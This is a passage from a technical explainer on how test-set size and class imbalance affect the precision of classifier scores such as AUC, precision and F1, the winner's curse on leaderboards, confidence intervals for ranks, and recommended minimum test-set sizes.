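Q₁ = A / (2 − A)  Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

The shortcut is exact if the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution. For the 109 scans, counting and the shortcut both give a standard error of 0.032.

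For an AUC of 0.90, Q₁ − A² is 0.0082 and Q₂ − A² is 0.0426. With 500 positives and 500 negatives, the standard error is 0.010, so the 95% margin is about ±0.02. With 20 positives and 980 negatives, the margin is about ±0.09, although the test set still has 1,000 cases.

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error | 95% margin | Margin with unlimited negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0.010 | ±0.020 | ±0.018 |
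| 200 | 800 | 0.015 | ±0.029 | ±0.029 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.021 | ±0.041 | ±0.040 |
| 50 | 950 | 0.029 | ±0.058 | ±0.057 |
| 20 | 980 | 0.046 | ±0.091 | ±0.090 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.065 | ±0.128 | ±0.128 |

With 10 positives, the margin runs past 1, the highest possible AUC, which is a sign that the normal approximation is breaking down.

### The floor set by the positives

The last column of the table shows that extra negatives soon stop helping. As n₋ grows, the variance approaches (Q₂ − A²)/n₊, which for a given AUC depends only on the number of positives. With unlimited negatives, a researcher would know exactly what share of all negatives each positive outscores, and the AUC would be the average of those shares. In the example, the shares have a standard deviation of 0.206, so the average of 20 of them has a standard error of 0.206/√20, or 0.046. Adding negatives cannot bring the standard error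 below that. At an AUC of 0.90, a margin of ±0.02 takes at least 410 positives, however many negatives there are.

One of the test sets that André and colleagues used contains 6,541 images of skin lesions, of which 117 belong to the rarer class. For a model with an AUC of 0.90, the formula gives a margin of ±0.037. A balanced set of about 280 images would give the same margin.

The floor on the margin of error depends on how the scores are distributed, so the shortcut can mislead. Under its exponential assumption, an AUC of 0.90 means that the positives' scores are on average nine times as high as the negatives' and nine times as spread out, so some positives score very low. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, the margin with 20 positives is ±0.066 rather than ±0.091, and a margin of ±0.02 takes at least 215 positives rather than 410. With 500 cases in each class,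 the two assumptions give nearly the same margin (±0.019 and ±0.020). The shortcut is therefore safe for balanced test sets but rough for very unbalanced ones. A researcher who already has scores from validation data can estimate Q₁ and Q₂ from those.

### Comparing two models on the same cases

The shares also lead to a standard error that needs no assumption about the distribution of scores. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, introduced the method that most statistics software now uses. For each positive, it computes the share of negatives that score lower. For each negative, it computes the share of positives that score higher. If S₊² is the variance of the positives' shares and S₋² that of the negatives' shares, the variance of the AUC is

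S₊²/n₊ + S₋²/n₋

To compare two models on the same cases, we subtract one model's share from the other's for each case and put the variances of these differences into the same formula. The square root of the result is the standard error of the gap between the two AUCs, and the gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. This is the AUC counterpart of McNemar's test. Subtracting removes most of the effect of a positive that both models score badly, because its share is low in both.

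In terms of the two separate standard errors, the variance of the gap is

SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

where r is the correlation between the two AUC estimates. If the models were tested on different patients, r is zero and the two variances simply add, as the software manual MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves* sets out. For three or more models, the manual describes an overall test of whether all the AUCs are equal, to run before any pairwise comparison. An older approach, from *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), assumes bell-shaped score distributions and uses a printed table to convert the correlation between the two models' ratings into r.

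Suppose one model has an AUC of 0.90 and the other 0.92, and r is 0.5. For 80% power, the gap of 0.02 has to be 2.8 standard errors. With n positives and n negatives, the variances of the two estimates are about 0.0508/n and 0.0407/n, so the variance of the gap is 0.0460/n, and

n = 7.85 × 0.0460 / 0.02² ≈ 900

With balanced classes, the comparison needs about 900 positives and 900 negatives. At 2% prevalence, it needs about 770 positives, which requires collecting about 38,500 cases.

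| Correlation between the estimates | Balanced test set | 2% prevalence: positives | 2% prevalence: all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 + 1,800 | 1,530 | 76,700 |
| 0.5 | 900 + 900 | 770 | 38,500 |
| 0.8 | 370 + 370 | 310 | 15,600 |

In the middle row, the unbalanced set needs 130 fewer positives than the balanced one but almost 37,000 more negatives. Prevalence does not change the true AUC, so a researcher can include extra positives, as long as they resemble those found in actual use. A set with only 20 positives is nearly useless for such comparisons, because even a perfect model, with an AUC of 1, would lead the 0.90 model by only about 2.2 standard errors, short of the 2.8 needed for 80% power.

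### Intervals for real classifiers

Formulas rest on assumptions about scores, so it helps to check them against real models. The simulation in which André and colleagues compared intervals for accuracy also covered AUC and four other classification scores. They tested 19 models on each of 12 tasks, 228 combinations in all, and the tasks included X-rays, ultrasound images, retinal photographs and colonoscopy images. They drew test sets of 10 to 250 cases from distributions fitted to the models' outputs, and larger sets for some scores, up to 1,000 cases for AUC.

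As with accuracy, a typical interval was about 0.1 wide at roughly 250 cases. At about 1,000 cases, it had narrowed to 0.05 for balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies within each class) but was still wider than that for AUC. The AUC result agrees with the Hanley–McNeil formula, which gives a width of 0.055 for an AUC of 0.80 with 500 cases in each class. Coverage was less of a problem for AUC than width. On a typical task, about 25 cases were enough for the intervals to contain the true AUC 92.5% of the time. The observed figures are medians over tasks with very different class mixes, and a task with a rarer class would need more cases.

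With more than two classes, the result also depends on how the researcher combines the classes. Macro-averaging computes a score for each class against the rest and averages the scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Micro-averaging pools all the yes-or-no decisions and computes one score from them. André and colleagues found that macro-averaged scores needed more cases before their intervals were reliable. Plain accuracy, which is a micro-average, reached about 94% coverage at 50 cases, while balanced accuracy, a macro-average, needed three times as many to do the same. The widths of the intervals did not differ consistently.

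Two of the test sets show why macro-averages are unreliable when some classes are rare. One has 127 images in five classes, two of which have only six images each. The other has 823 images in six classes, the smallest of which has only two images. A macro-averaged AUC on that set gives a sixth of the weight to an AUC estimated from two positives.

Coverage was also worst on small, unbalanced test sets. With 50 cases, 15 of the 228 combinations had unusually poor coverage for accuracy, and all 15 were on unbalanced tasks. Eight were on the skin-lesion set, where the confidence interval for several models with 98% accuracy contained the true value less than 60% of the time.

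The cause is probably the extreme accuracy, not the imbalance itself, because the coverage of an interval for accuracy depends only on the true accuracy and the number of cases. On the skin-lesion set, a model that puts every image in the common class is right 98.2% of the time. It would make no errors on about 40% of random sets of 50 images, and on those sets both the bootstrap and Wald intervals shrink to the single point 100%. The Wilson interval does not have this problem. Almost all of the other failures came from models with accuracies below 20%, where the same problem occurs at the other end of the scale.

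Class imbalance directly makes estimates of balanced accuracy less reliable. On the same tasks with 50 cases, 18 of 23 failures were on unbalanced sets, and one confidence interval contained the true value only 8% of the time. A random set of 50 skin lesions contains on average less than one image from the rarer class, so half of the score typically depends on one image or none.

### Which bootstrap intervals hold up

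Many researchers use the bootstrap for scores such as AUC, and there are several ways to turn the scores of the redrawn test sets into an interval. Suppose the measured AUC is 0.90 and the middle 95% of redrawn AUCs run from 0.78 to 0.98. The percentile bootstrap reports that range. The basic bootstrap treats the distances from the measured score as errors and flips them around it, so the 0.12 below becomes 0.12 above and the interval runs from 0.82 to 1.02. The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) bootstrap also takes its limits from the redrawn scores, but it moves the cut-offs away from the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to correct for bias and skew.

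André and colleagues found that the percentile bootstrap was the most robust across all settings. The BCa bootstrap had slightly better coverage for AUC, but it failed badly for the median of a per-image score, where its coverage got worse as the test set grew. The basic bootstrap was almost always the worst. It did well only for macro-averaged average precision, where the other two did poorly. BCa is the default in SciPy, a Python library that many machine-learning researchers use, and it is a good choice for AUC. André and colleagues did not test the Hanley–McNeil or DeLong intervals.

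Banks often face the harder case of very few positives. A bank may have fewer than 1,000 large corporate borrowers, of whom fewer than 20 default in a year, and want to know whether its credit scores separate the defaulters from the rest. Tasche (2009), in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, simulated this with 5 to 50 defaulters and 250 other borrowers. He drew the scores from two normal distributions with a true AUC of 0.716, and in a second version used 17 rating grades instead of scores. For each number of defaulters, he generated 100 datasets and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true AUC. The table compares the basic bootstrap with an interval that assumes the AUC estimate is normally distributed.

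| Defaulters | Scores: bootstrap | Scores: normal | Grades: bootstrap | Grades: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82 | 88 | 74 | 81 |
| 10 | 86 | 87 | 88 | 91 |
| 15 | 88 | 92 | 87 | 90 |
| 20 | 95 | 95 | 90 | 93 |
| 25 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| 50 | 95 | 95 | 94 | 95 |

With 100 datasets per row, a method with a true coverage of 95% would usually score between 91% and 99%. The bootstrap's shortfall at 5 to 15 defaulters is therefore too large to be chance, but differences of two or three points between the methods may not be.

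Tasche also checked whether each interval contained 0.5, the AUC of a useless score. With five defaulters, the bootstrap interval for the continuous scores included 0.5 in 38 of 100 datasets. The Mann–Whitney test, which uses the same pair comparisons and has an exact version for small samples, detected no difference in 57. The bootstrap interval was too narrow, since it ruled out 0.5 much more often than an exact test did, and Tasche concluded that this was true with 20 or fewer defaulters.

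Part of the reason is that five defaulters can be redrawn in only 126 different combinations, so 1,000 redraws mostly repeat one another, while ten defaulters allow more than 92,000. That limit affects every bootstrap method, but Tasche tested only the basic version, which André and colleagues found the weakest. His results therefore do not show that the percentile bootstrap does as badly. They do support the normal interval when there are fewer than 20 positives, although at five positives its coverage also fell well short of 95%.

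When positives are rare, the bootstrap should resample the two classes separately, as Tasche did. Otherwise, if a test set has three positives, about 5% of the resamples will contain none, and their AUC will be undefined.

### Precision, F1 and average precision

AUC estimates the same quantity at any prevalence, and only its uncertainty changes. For precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, the quantity itself changes. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, write it as

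precision = TPR × η / ( TPR × η + FPR × (1 − η) )

where η is the prevalence, TPR the share of positives the classifier flags (its sensitivity, or recall) and FPR the share of negatives it wrongly flags. Their example is a classifier that flags 60% of positives and 0.1% of negatives. On a balanced test set, its precision is 99.8%. At a prevalence of 1% it is 86%, at 0.1% it is 38%, and at 0.01% it is below 6%. A precision measured on a balanced test set therefore says very little about a screening programme for a rare disease.

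Changing the prevalence of positives can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose classifier C flags 80% of positives and 1% of negatives, while D flags 50% and 0.1%. At a prevalence of 10%, C has an F1 of 0.85 and D 0.66. At 0.1%, C has 0.14 and D 0.40, because C's false alarms far outnumber its correct ones. Brabec and colleagues show such reversals for both F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve, which average precision estimates. They recommend plotting these scores against prevalence, or at least stating the prevalence next to the score.

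Brabec and colleagues argue against the common practice of discarding cases until the test set has the same prevalence as the real population. Suppose a test set has 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, and the real prevalence is 0.1%. Matching that prevalence would leave only 10 positives, and the standard error of a 60% TPR would rise from 1.5 to 15 percentage points. It is better to keep every case, estimate TPR and FPR from the full set, and put the real prevalence into the formula.

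Estimating precision also requires enough false positives to estimate the FPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, 10,000 negatives produce only about ten false positives, so the 95% margin of error is 62% of the estimate. With 100 positives, the margin for a sensitivity of 60% is only 16% of the estimate. Brabec and colleagues prove that the resulting uncertainty in precision, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, never exceeds the larger of these two relative margins. Here that limit is 0.62, and the actual uncertainty reaches 0.42 at the least favourable prevalence. This test set has too few negatives, and it would need about 150,000 to reduce the FPR's relative margin to that of the sensitivity.

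It is also hard to compute a reliable confidence interval for average precision. André and colleagues found that percentile and BCa intervals for the macro-averaged version approached 95% coverage unusually slowly as the sample size grew. They suspect that the standard estimate of average precision tends to be too high, a bias that the basic bootstrap can correct, but this does not explain why the micro-averaged version did not have the same problem.

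Significance tests for F1 have a similar weakness. F1 is not an average over test examples, so McNemar's test cannot be used on it, and researchers use the bootstrap instead. Keller, Bengio and Wong (*Benchmarking Non-Parametric Statistical Tests*, 2005) checked how well this works using more than 800,000 Reuters news articles in 101 categories. They trained three text classifiers on about 8,000 articles and treated the remaining 798,809 as the whole population, so they knew which classifier was really better in each category. They drew 500 test sets of each size, from 100 to 6,000 articles, and ran several significance tests on each.

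The bootstrap test on F1 had the most power, but it gave too many false positives when the two classifiers were of very different types, particularly on small test sets. McNemar's test and a bootstrap test on the difference in error rates were conservative and had low power even on large test sets when the classifiers were similar. Larger test sets improved all the tests. Results for some conditions came from a single category, so they are weaker evidence than the size of the collection suggests.

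### Are the wide intervals a fault of AUC?

*The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2023), a paper on risk assessment, argues that AUC handles class imbalance poorly because its confidence intervals are wider when the classes are unbalanced. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (Baker, Bosch and colleagues, 2024) replies that the intervals are wider but that this is a weak objection. A formula can be used to calculate how much imbalance widens the interval for AUC, and imbalance harms other scores more than it harms AUC.

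Accuracy has several closed-form confidence intervals, including the Wilson interval, so Baker and colleagues are wrong to say in their reply that it needs the bootstrap. Their main point still holds, as a comparison of four scores on 1,000 cases shows. All four have a true value of 0.90, and the margins of error come from the standard-error formulas.

| Score | Margin with 500 positives | Margin with 20 positives |
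|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | ±0.019 | ±0.019 |
| Balanced accuracy | ±0.019 | ±0.066 |
| AUC | ±0.020 | ±0.091 |
| Sensitivity | ±0.026 | ±0.131 |

Every score that depends on how the model treats positives becomes less certain when there are only 20 of them, and sensitivity, the simplest, is affected most. Accuracy keeps its narrow interval because 98% of the cases are now negative. A model that labels every case negative would have an accuracy of 98% with a margin of less than one point, but that figure wouldn't show whether the model can find a positive. The wide interval for AUC reflects how little 20 positives can show, and reporting accuracy instead would hide that uncertainty without reducing it.

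The margin of error depends partly on the formula. With 20 positives, the exponential shortcut gives ±0.091 and the bell-curve assumption gives ±0.066, so the shortcut may overstate the uncertainty by more than a third. DeLong's method makes no such assumption, but with 20 positives its variance estimate is noisy.

A better argument against AUC for rare classes is that it gives equal weight to all false-positive rates, including those that no hospital or bank would accept. If 0.1% of cases are positive, a threshold that flags 30% of the negatives produces at least 300 false alarms for every true one, yet it counts towards the AUC like any other. Brabec and colleagues therefore consider the area under the precision–recall curve more suitable when the imbalance is heavy. Baker and colleagues suggest the partial AUC, which covers only a chosen range of thresholds. The margin of error for both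 measures still depends on how many positives the test set has.

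## What happens when many models are ranked on one small test set?

In 2020, plant scientists ran the Global Wheat Challenge, a machine-learning competition on Kaggle. As many as 2,245 people competed to locate every wheat head, the part that holds the grain, in photographs of fields. The top three entries scored 0.6897, 0.6879 and 0.6839 and shared $15,000. Pavão notes in *How to judge a competition* that fourth place scored only 0.0001 less than third and won nothing.

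*Global Wheat Challenge 2020*, the organisers' analysis (David, Ogidi and colleagues, 2021), lists about 1,280 test images. The dataset has about 40 wheat heads per image, so one more correct head would raise an image's score by about 0.025. A gap of 0.0001 in the average score therefore equals at most about five wheat heads over the whole test set.

The organisers later corrected labelling errors and rewrote the scoring code. They also gave every site equal weight, because more than three quarters of the test images came from one Japanese source. Under the new rules, the entry originally in second place would have come first, the ninth-place entry second, and the third-place entry lower than 100th. These shifts show how little separated the entries, but they don't measure the effect of chance in the choice of images, because they came from a change in the rules.

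### The winner's curse

Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 90% and make their errors independently of one another. On 500 test examples, each measured score has a standard error of 1.34 points. The largest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the smallest is equally far below it. The highest score should therefore be about 92.5% and the lowest about 87.5%, a spread of five points among equally accurate models.

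When many models are ranked on one small test set, the top model's measured score tends to exceed its true score. This is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. The size of the effect depends on the number of models and on the test set.

| Models, all truly 90% accurate | Excess of the top score, 500 examples | Excess, 10,000 examples |
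|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points | 0.2 points |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

When many models are ranked on a small test set, the best one can easily miss first place. If one of 20 models has a true accuracy of 91% and the other 19 have 90%, the better model comes first on only about 16% of test sets of 500 examples, but on about 91% of test sets of 10,000.

The overlap between real models' errors makes the effect smaller. Suppose that the right and wrong answers of any two models have a correlation of ρ. Part of the chance error is then common to all the models and moves their scores up or down together. Only the rest affects the gaps between them, and its standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times the standard error. For the 20 identical models and 500 examples:

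| Correlation ρ | Disagreement rate | Expected top score | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 92.5% | 5.0 points |
| 0.5 | 9% | 91.8% | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.6% | 91.1% | 2.2 |

A significance test designed for one planned comparison does not protect against false differences when many models are ranked. If twenty equally accurate models make independent errors, the expected gap between best and worst is 2.6 standard errors, well above the threshold of 1.96. Testing all 190 pairs at the 5% level would produce nine or ten false differences on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which here raises the threshold to 3.65 standard errors. Detecting a one-point gap at 10% disagreement then takes about 20,200 shared examples instead of 7,850.

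Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, applied this correction to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. They compared the leader with each of the other nine submissions in the provisional top ten, using 8,400 fresh examples. After the correction, only the submissions in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader.

### The coin-flip classifier

In *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023, revised September 2026), Møllersen and Holsbø imagine a contest to predict the flips of a fair coin. A single classifier has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 flips right. With 1,000 independent classifiers, the chance that at least one does so is 18%, and its maker could then claim 90% accuracy on a task where nobody can do better than 50% on average.

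Their model of the top score starts from the probability P(x) that one classifier gets at most x test examples right. If m independent classifiers have the same true accuracy, the probability that none of them gets more than x right is P(x) multiplied by itself m times, P(x)^m. This gives the whole distribution of the top score. For a true accuracy of 90%, the expected values are:

| Classifiers | Test examples | Expected top score |
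|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 91.35% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 91.73% |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 91.96% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 92.94% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 90.96% |

An inflated top score also makes it harder for a better new classifier to rank first. On 3,000 examples, a new classifier with a true accuracy of about 91.1% is just good enough to count as significantly better than 90%, but it has only a 10% chance of reaching 91.73%, the expected top score of the 1,000 worse classifiers.

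Møllersen and Holsbø then made the model more realistic. From published figures on how often image classifiers agree, they estimated a correlation of 0.36 between two classifiers. Including this correlation lowered the expected top score from 91.73% to 91.40%. Letting the true accuracies differ as well, with the best still at 90%, lowered it to 91.01%. The top score also became more variable, because correlated classifiers all benefit from an easy test set, so the upper end of its 95% range fell only from 92.1% to 91.7%.

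The best observed score exceeds the true score by much more for an AUC estimated from few positives than for accuracy, because the AUC's standard error is larger. Møllersen and Holsbø simulated 1,000 classifiers, each with a true AUC of 0.90, on 3,000 cases, of which 51 were positive. The expected best AUC was 0.956, an excess of 0.056, compared with 0.017 for accuracy on a test set of the same size. The simulation treats the classifiers as independent, so the excess in a real contest would be smaller.

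They also tried to remove the excess from the results of three Kaggle contests. Their correction, a version of the James–Stein estimator, pulls all the measured scores towards a common value to get plausible true scores. It chooses the common value so that testing models with these true scores would, on average, produce the top score observed in the contest. The highest plausible true score is the corrected record.

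In a contest on predicting obesity risk, with 3,558 teams and 13,840 test examples, the correction lowered the record only from 91.16% to 90.50%, but about a quarter of the entries scored above the corrected value. In a contest on recognising melanoma, the record AUC fell from 0.949 to 0.899, and almost two thirds of the entries scored above that. In a third contest, on diseases of the cassava plant, the winner scored 91.3% and the runner-up 90.4% on about 15,000 images. Luck probably doesn't explain that lead, and Møllersen and Holsbø advise against using their correction there because outliers distort it.

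The melanoma figure is the least certain. Two other versions of the estimator gave 0.880 and 0.940, and all of them assume independent classifiers, although the teams shared training data and often started from similar models. By the square-root rule above, a correlation of 0.75 would halve the excess. But in simulations that used accuracy as the metric, the correction was too weak and left the record 0.5 to 1.3 points too high. The paper disputes only that the winning team's score would be as high on new patients, not the team's rank.

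*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) presents a newer method that allows any pattern of correlation between models. It redraws the test tasks many times to estimate how much of each score is due to selection. In one example, it lowered a leading language model's score by 0.9 points to 78.3%. It corrects the whole leaderboard because, among equally good models, scores near the top tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low.

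### Measuring the stability of a ranking

Ranking stability is how little the order of models changes when the test examples are redrawn. Kendall's τ (tau) is a common measure of agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones.

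Kendall's W compares any number of rankings at once. Suppose t redrawn test sets each give a ranking of m models. For each model, add up its t ranks. If the rankings agree, these totals differ widely, and if the rankings are random, the totals are all about the same. With S as the sum of the squared deviations of the totals from their average,

W = 12 S / ( t² (m³ − m) )

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if the totals are all equal.

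Pavão measured W on datasets from AutoDL, an automated machine learning competition. For each dataset and each test-set size, he ranked the competing models on 5,000 bootstrap samples of the test examples. With fewer than 1,000 examples, the rankings were unstable. At around 10,000, W was close to 1 on most datasets. He says a contest with many entrants of similar quality may need more than 10,000 test examples.

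Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings, can be close to 1 even when it is unclear which model is best. Suppose that ten models come out in the same order on every test set, except that the top two swap places on half of them. W is still 0.994, because most of the agreement comes from models that are far apart and easy to rank.

In *PubTables-v2* (Smock, Sokolov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for extracting tables from document pages, small test sets ordered models with neighbouring ranks less reliably than models further apart. The researchers drew 1,000 random subsets of each size from 7,680 test pages and compared the order of the models on each subset with the order on the full set. At 63 pages, about 90% of all pairs of models were in the same order, which corresponds to an average τ of 0.8, but only 67% of pairs with neighbouring ranks were, where guessing would give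 50%. The figure for neighbouring pairs was about 76% at 500 pages and reached 90% only at 4,000. The complete ranking matched in fewer than 1% of subsets of 63 pages and in 33% of subsets of 4,000.

These percentages are probably too favourable for the larger subsets. A subset of 4,000 pages contains more than half of the full set, so the two share much of their sampling error. The subset's scores differ from the full set's only about 0.7 times as much as they differ from the true scores. A new test set of 4,000 pages would agree with the full set less often.

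### A confidence interval for a rank

A leaderboard can show a range of ranks for each model. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe the calculation for ranking countries by the performance of their schools, and it works the same way for models on a benchmark. To find the interval for model A:

1. Compute the gap between A's score and that of each other model, with its standard error. If the models share test examples, this is the paired standard error.
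2. Simulate chance errors for all the models, with the variances and correlations estimated from the data. In each simulation, record the largest gap in standard errors between A and any other model. The value that 95% of these maxima stay below is the multiplier, which replaces 1.96.
3. Put an interval of that many standard errors around each gap.
4. Count the models that are clearly better than A, because the whole interval is on their side of zero, and those that are clearly worse.

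If b of p models are clearly better than model A and w are clearly worse, A's rank lies between b + 1 and p − w.

Suppose 20 models have measured accuracies from 95% down to 85.5%, in steps of half a point, and the gap between any two has a standard error of one point, as it would with 1,000 shared examples and a 10% disagreement rate. The multiplier on the standard error is about 2.9, so a model has to lead another by at least three points, or six places, to be clearly better. The top model's rank is therefore between 1 and 6, and the tenth model's is between 5 and 15.

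Each of these intervals is valid for one model chosen in advance. For all 20 to be correct at once with 95% probability, the simulation has to use the largest gap over all pairs of models, which raises the multiplier to about 3.5. The top model's interval then becomes ranks 1 to 8, and the tenth model's becomes ranks 3 to 17. If neighbouring models are half a point apart, the benchmark would need about 50,000 examples to determine every rank exactly.

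An ordinary bootstrap treats the measured scores as true, so any lead a model got by luck is built into every redraw. The range of ranks that each model gets across the redraws is therefore not a substitute for the multiplier. In the obesity contest, treating the measured scores as true gave an expected top score of 91.59%, higher than the 91.16% that the winner reached.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) argues that intervals for ranks are more useful than intervals for scores, partly because the score intervals of two models can overlap even when a paired comparison on the same questions clearly separates them. Buyers and contest organisers can also use rank intervals to see which models are among the best. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) sorts models into those that are certainly in the top K, those that are certainly not, and those for which the data are inconclusive.

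Some benchmarks leave more of a ranking undecided than others. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) computed rank intervals for a group of language models on four benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, every model had a single possible rank. On GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, ranks five to seven remained undecided. The data did not establish which of the top two models was better on MT-Bench, which tests conversation, or on ACEBench, which tests software tool use.

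### When entrants see their scores

So far, we have assumed that each model is scored on the test set only once. In a contest, people submit a model, see its score, change the model and submit again, so the later models depend on the test set. This can produce adaptive overfitting, in which models fit chance features of the test examples and score better on them than on new data.

Testing many models reduces precision only slightly if they are all fixed before any are tested. On 10,000 examples, a standard bound guarantees with 95% probability that one classifier's measured accuracy is within 1.4 points of its true accuracy. For 1,000 classifiers, it guarantees with the same probability that all of them are within 2.3 points. The margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of classifiers. The guarantee does not hold if test results influence the design of later models.

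Blum and Hardt show how an entrant could exploit leaderboard scores without learning anything about the task. Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 examples with yes-or-no answers. The entrant submits lists of random answers, each of which scores about 50%, give or take 0.8 points. They discard the lists that score below 50% and combine the rest by majority vote on each example. The remaining lists agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, by 0.6 points on average, and the vote adds up these small advantages. After 500 submissions, the combined list would score about 58% on the leaderboard but still 50% on other examples. The excess over 50% grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of examples.

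Kaggle defends against this by splitting the test set. Entrants see their scores on the public part during the contest, and their scores on the private part decide the final ranking. Kaggle also limits the number of submissions and rounds the scores, but at the time of the study it rounded to five decimal places, which was far too fine to stop the attack.

Blum and Hardt proposed a different leaderboard, the Ladder. It reports a new score only if the submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one point, an entrant can see at most about 100 improvements, however many models they submit, which limits how much they can learn about the hidden answers. For k submissions and n test examples, the worst-case error grows with the cube root of log(kn)/n, so it increases very slowly with the number of submissions. This guarantee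 covers only the best score so far, which is all a leaderboard needs.

Choosing the margin in advance is difficult, so the Ladder also has a version that sets it automatically. A submission has to beat the previous best by one standard error of the paired difference, a lenient significance test at roughly the 15% level. In a simulation of the random-answer attack with 4,000 examples, this version had only a small bias, while the error of the Kaggle leaderboard grew quickly. On 1,785 real submissions from the photo contest, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle, with a few changes among the top ten. The Ladder is weaker if one person enters under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

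### Little overfitting in practice

Ordinary competitors don't seem to do anything like this attack, even by accident. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al.) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If entrants had fitted the noise in the public examples, their public scores would have risen while their private scores stayed the same.

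In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores generally rose together, and even one with 35,247 submissions showed no large gap between them. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the deviations in the four largest competitions were about one point at most. Five of the 34 had larger average gaps. One had split its data unevenly, three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples, and the fifth had drawn about 4,000 examples from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues attribute these gaps to the faulty split and noise. The 86 competitions with other metrics, including 40 with AUC, looked similar, but the data were too coarse to calculate error bars for them.

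A stricter test found traces of overfitting. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split of the test set would produce a gap between public and private accuracy as large as the observed one. Very large gaps were more common than expected by chance, especially among the top submissions. However, the calculation treats submissions as independent, which they aren't, and on large test sets even a tiny gap is statistically significant. They conclude that overfitting may have occurred but was too small to matter.

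Blum and Hardt had suggested a reason, which is that someone who keeps a change to a model only when it clearly improves the score is in effect following the Ladder's rule. Roelofs and colleagues measured overfitting only to the public examples and assumed that entrants did not adapt their models to the private ones. But entrants receive the private examples without the answers, and all three winners of the wheat contest trained on their own models' predictions for the test images.

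### Accurate scores and an unreliable order

The Kaggle result does not show that the rankings were reliable. Overfitting would make public scores systematically higher than private scores. Close entrants can change order without any such bias, because the differences between them may be much smaller than the chance error in either score.

Suppose 100 entrants have true accuracies spread evenly between 90.0% and 90.5%, and the public and private test sets have 10,000 examples each. No entrant overfits, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5. Nearly every score is within 0.6 points of the true accuracy, so a plot of private against public accuracy, on a scale from 50% to 100%, would show all the entrants in a tight cluster on the diagonal. But the part of the chance error that differs between models has a standard deviation of 0.21 points, while the true accuracies have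 a standard deviation of 0.14. The public and private rankings would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.3, and many entrants would move dozens of places.

The "shake-up" is Kaggle users' name for the changes in rank when the private scores come out. Roelofs and colleagues left these changes out of their analysis because noise alone can cause large ones. A private test set prevents entrants from fitting their models to the final scores, but it doesn't remove the winner's curse, since the winner still has the best of many noisy private scores.

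Pavão calls this problem "organizer overfitting". The organisers choose a winner based on one set of test examples, hoping it will also do best on new ones. Having more entrants makes the contest look more successful, but it also increases the risk that the organisers choose the wrong model.

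## What minimum test-set sizes have been recommended?

Published recommendations for minimum test-set size range from 75 cases to several hundred thousand, mostly because they serve different purposes. Some authors wanted to measure one classifier's error rate and others wanted to tell two classifiers apart, while medical statisticians also had to check whether predicted risks were accurate. Comparing the recommendations requires working out how much precision each size gives.

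### A hundred expected errors

Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998), in *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?*, wanted to know how many handwritten characters a recognition program must read before its measured error rate is reliable. Pavão passes their answer on to contest organisers as a rule of thumb:

n = 100 / p

Here p is the expected error rate of the best classifier, which organisers can estimate from how often people get the task wrong. A test set of this size produces about 100 errors whatever p is. When errors are rare, the standard error of the measured error rate is close to √(p/n), or 1/√(np) as a share of p. This share depends only on np, the expected number of errors. With 100 errors it is 10%, so the 95% margin is about a fifth of the error rate.

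| Error rate | Examples by the rule | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | ±3.5 |
| 10% | 1,000 | ±1.9 |
| 1% | 10,000 | ±0.2 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | ±0.02 |

A test set that is large enough today can therefore become too small as models improve. A set of 1,000 examples suits a 10% error rate, but a model with a 1% error rate makes only about ten errors on it.

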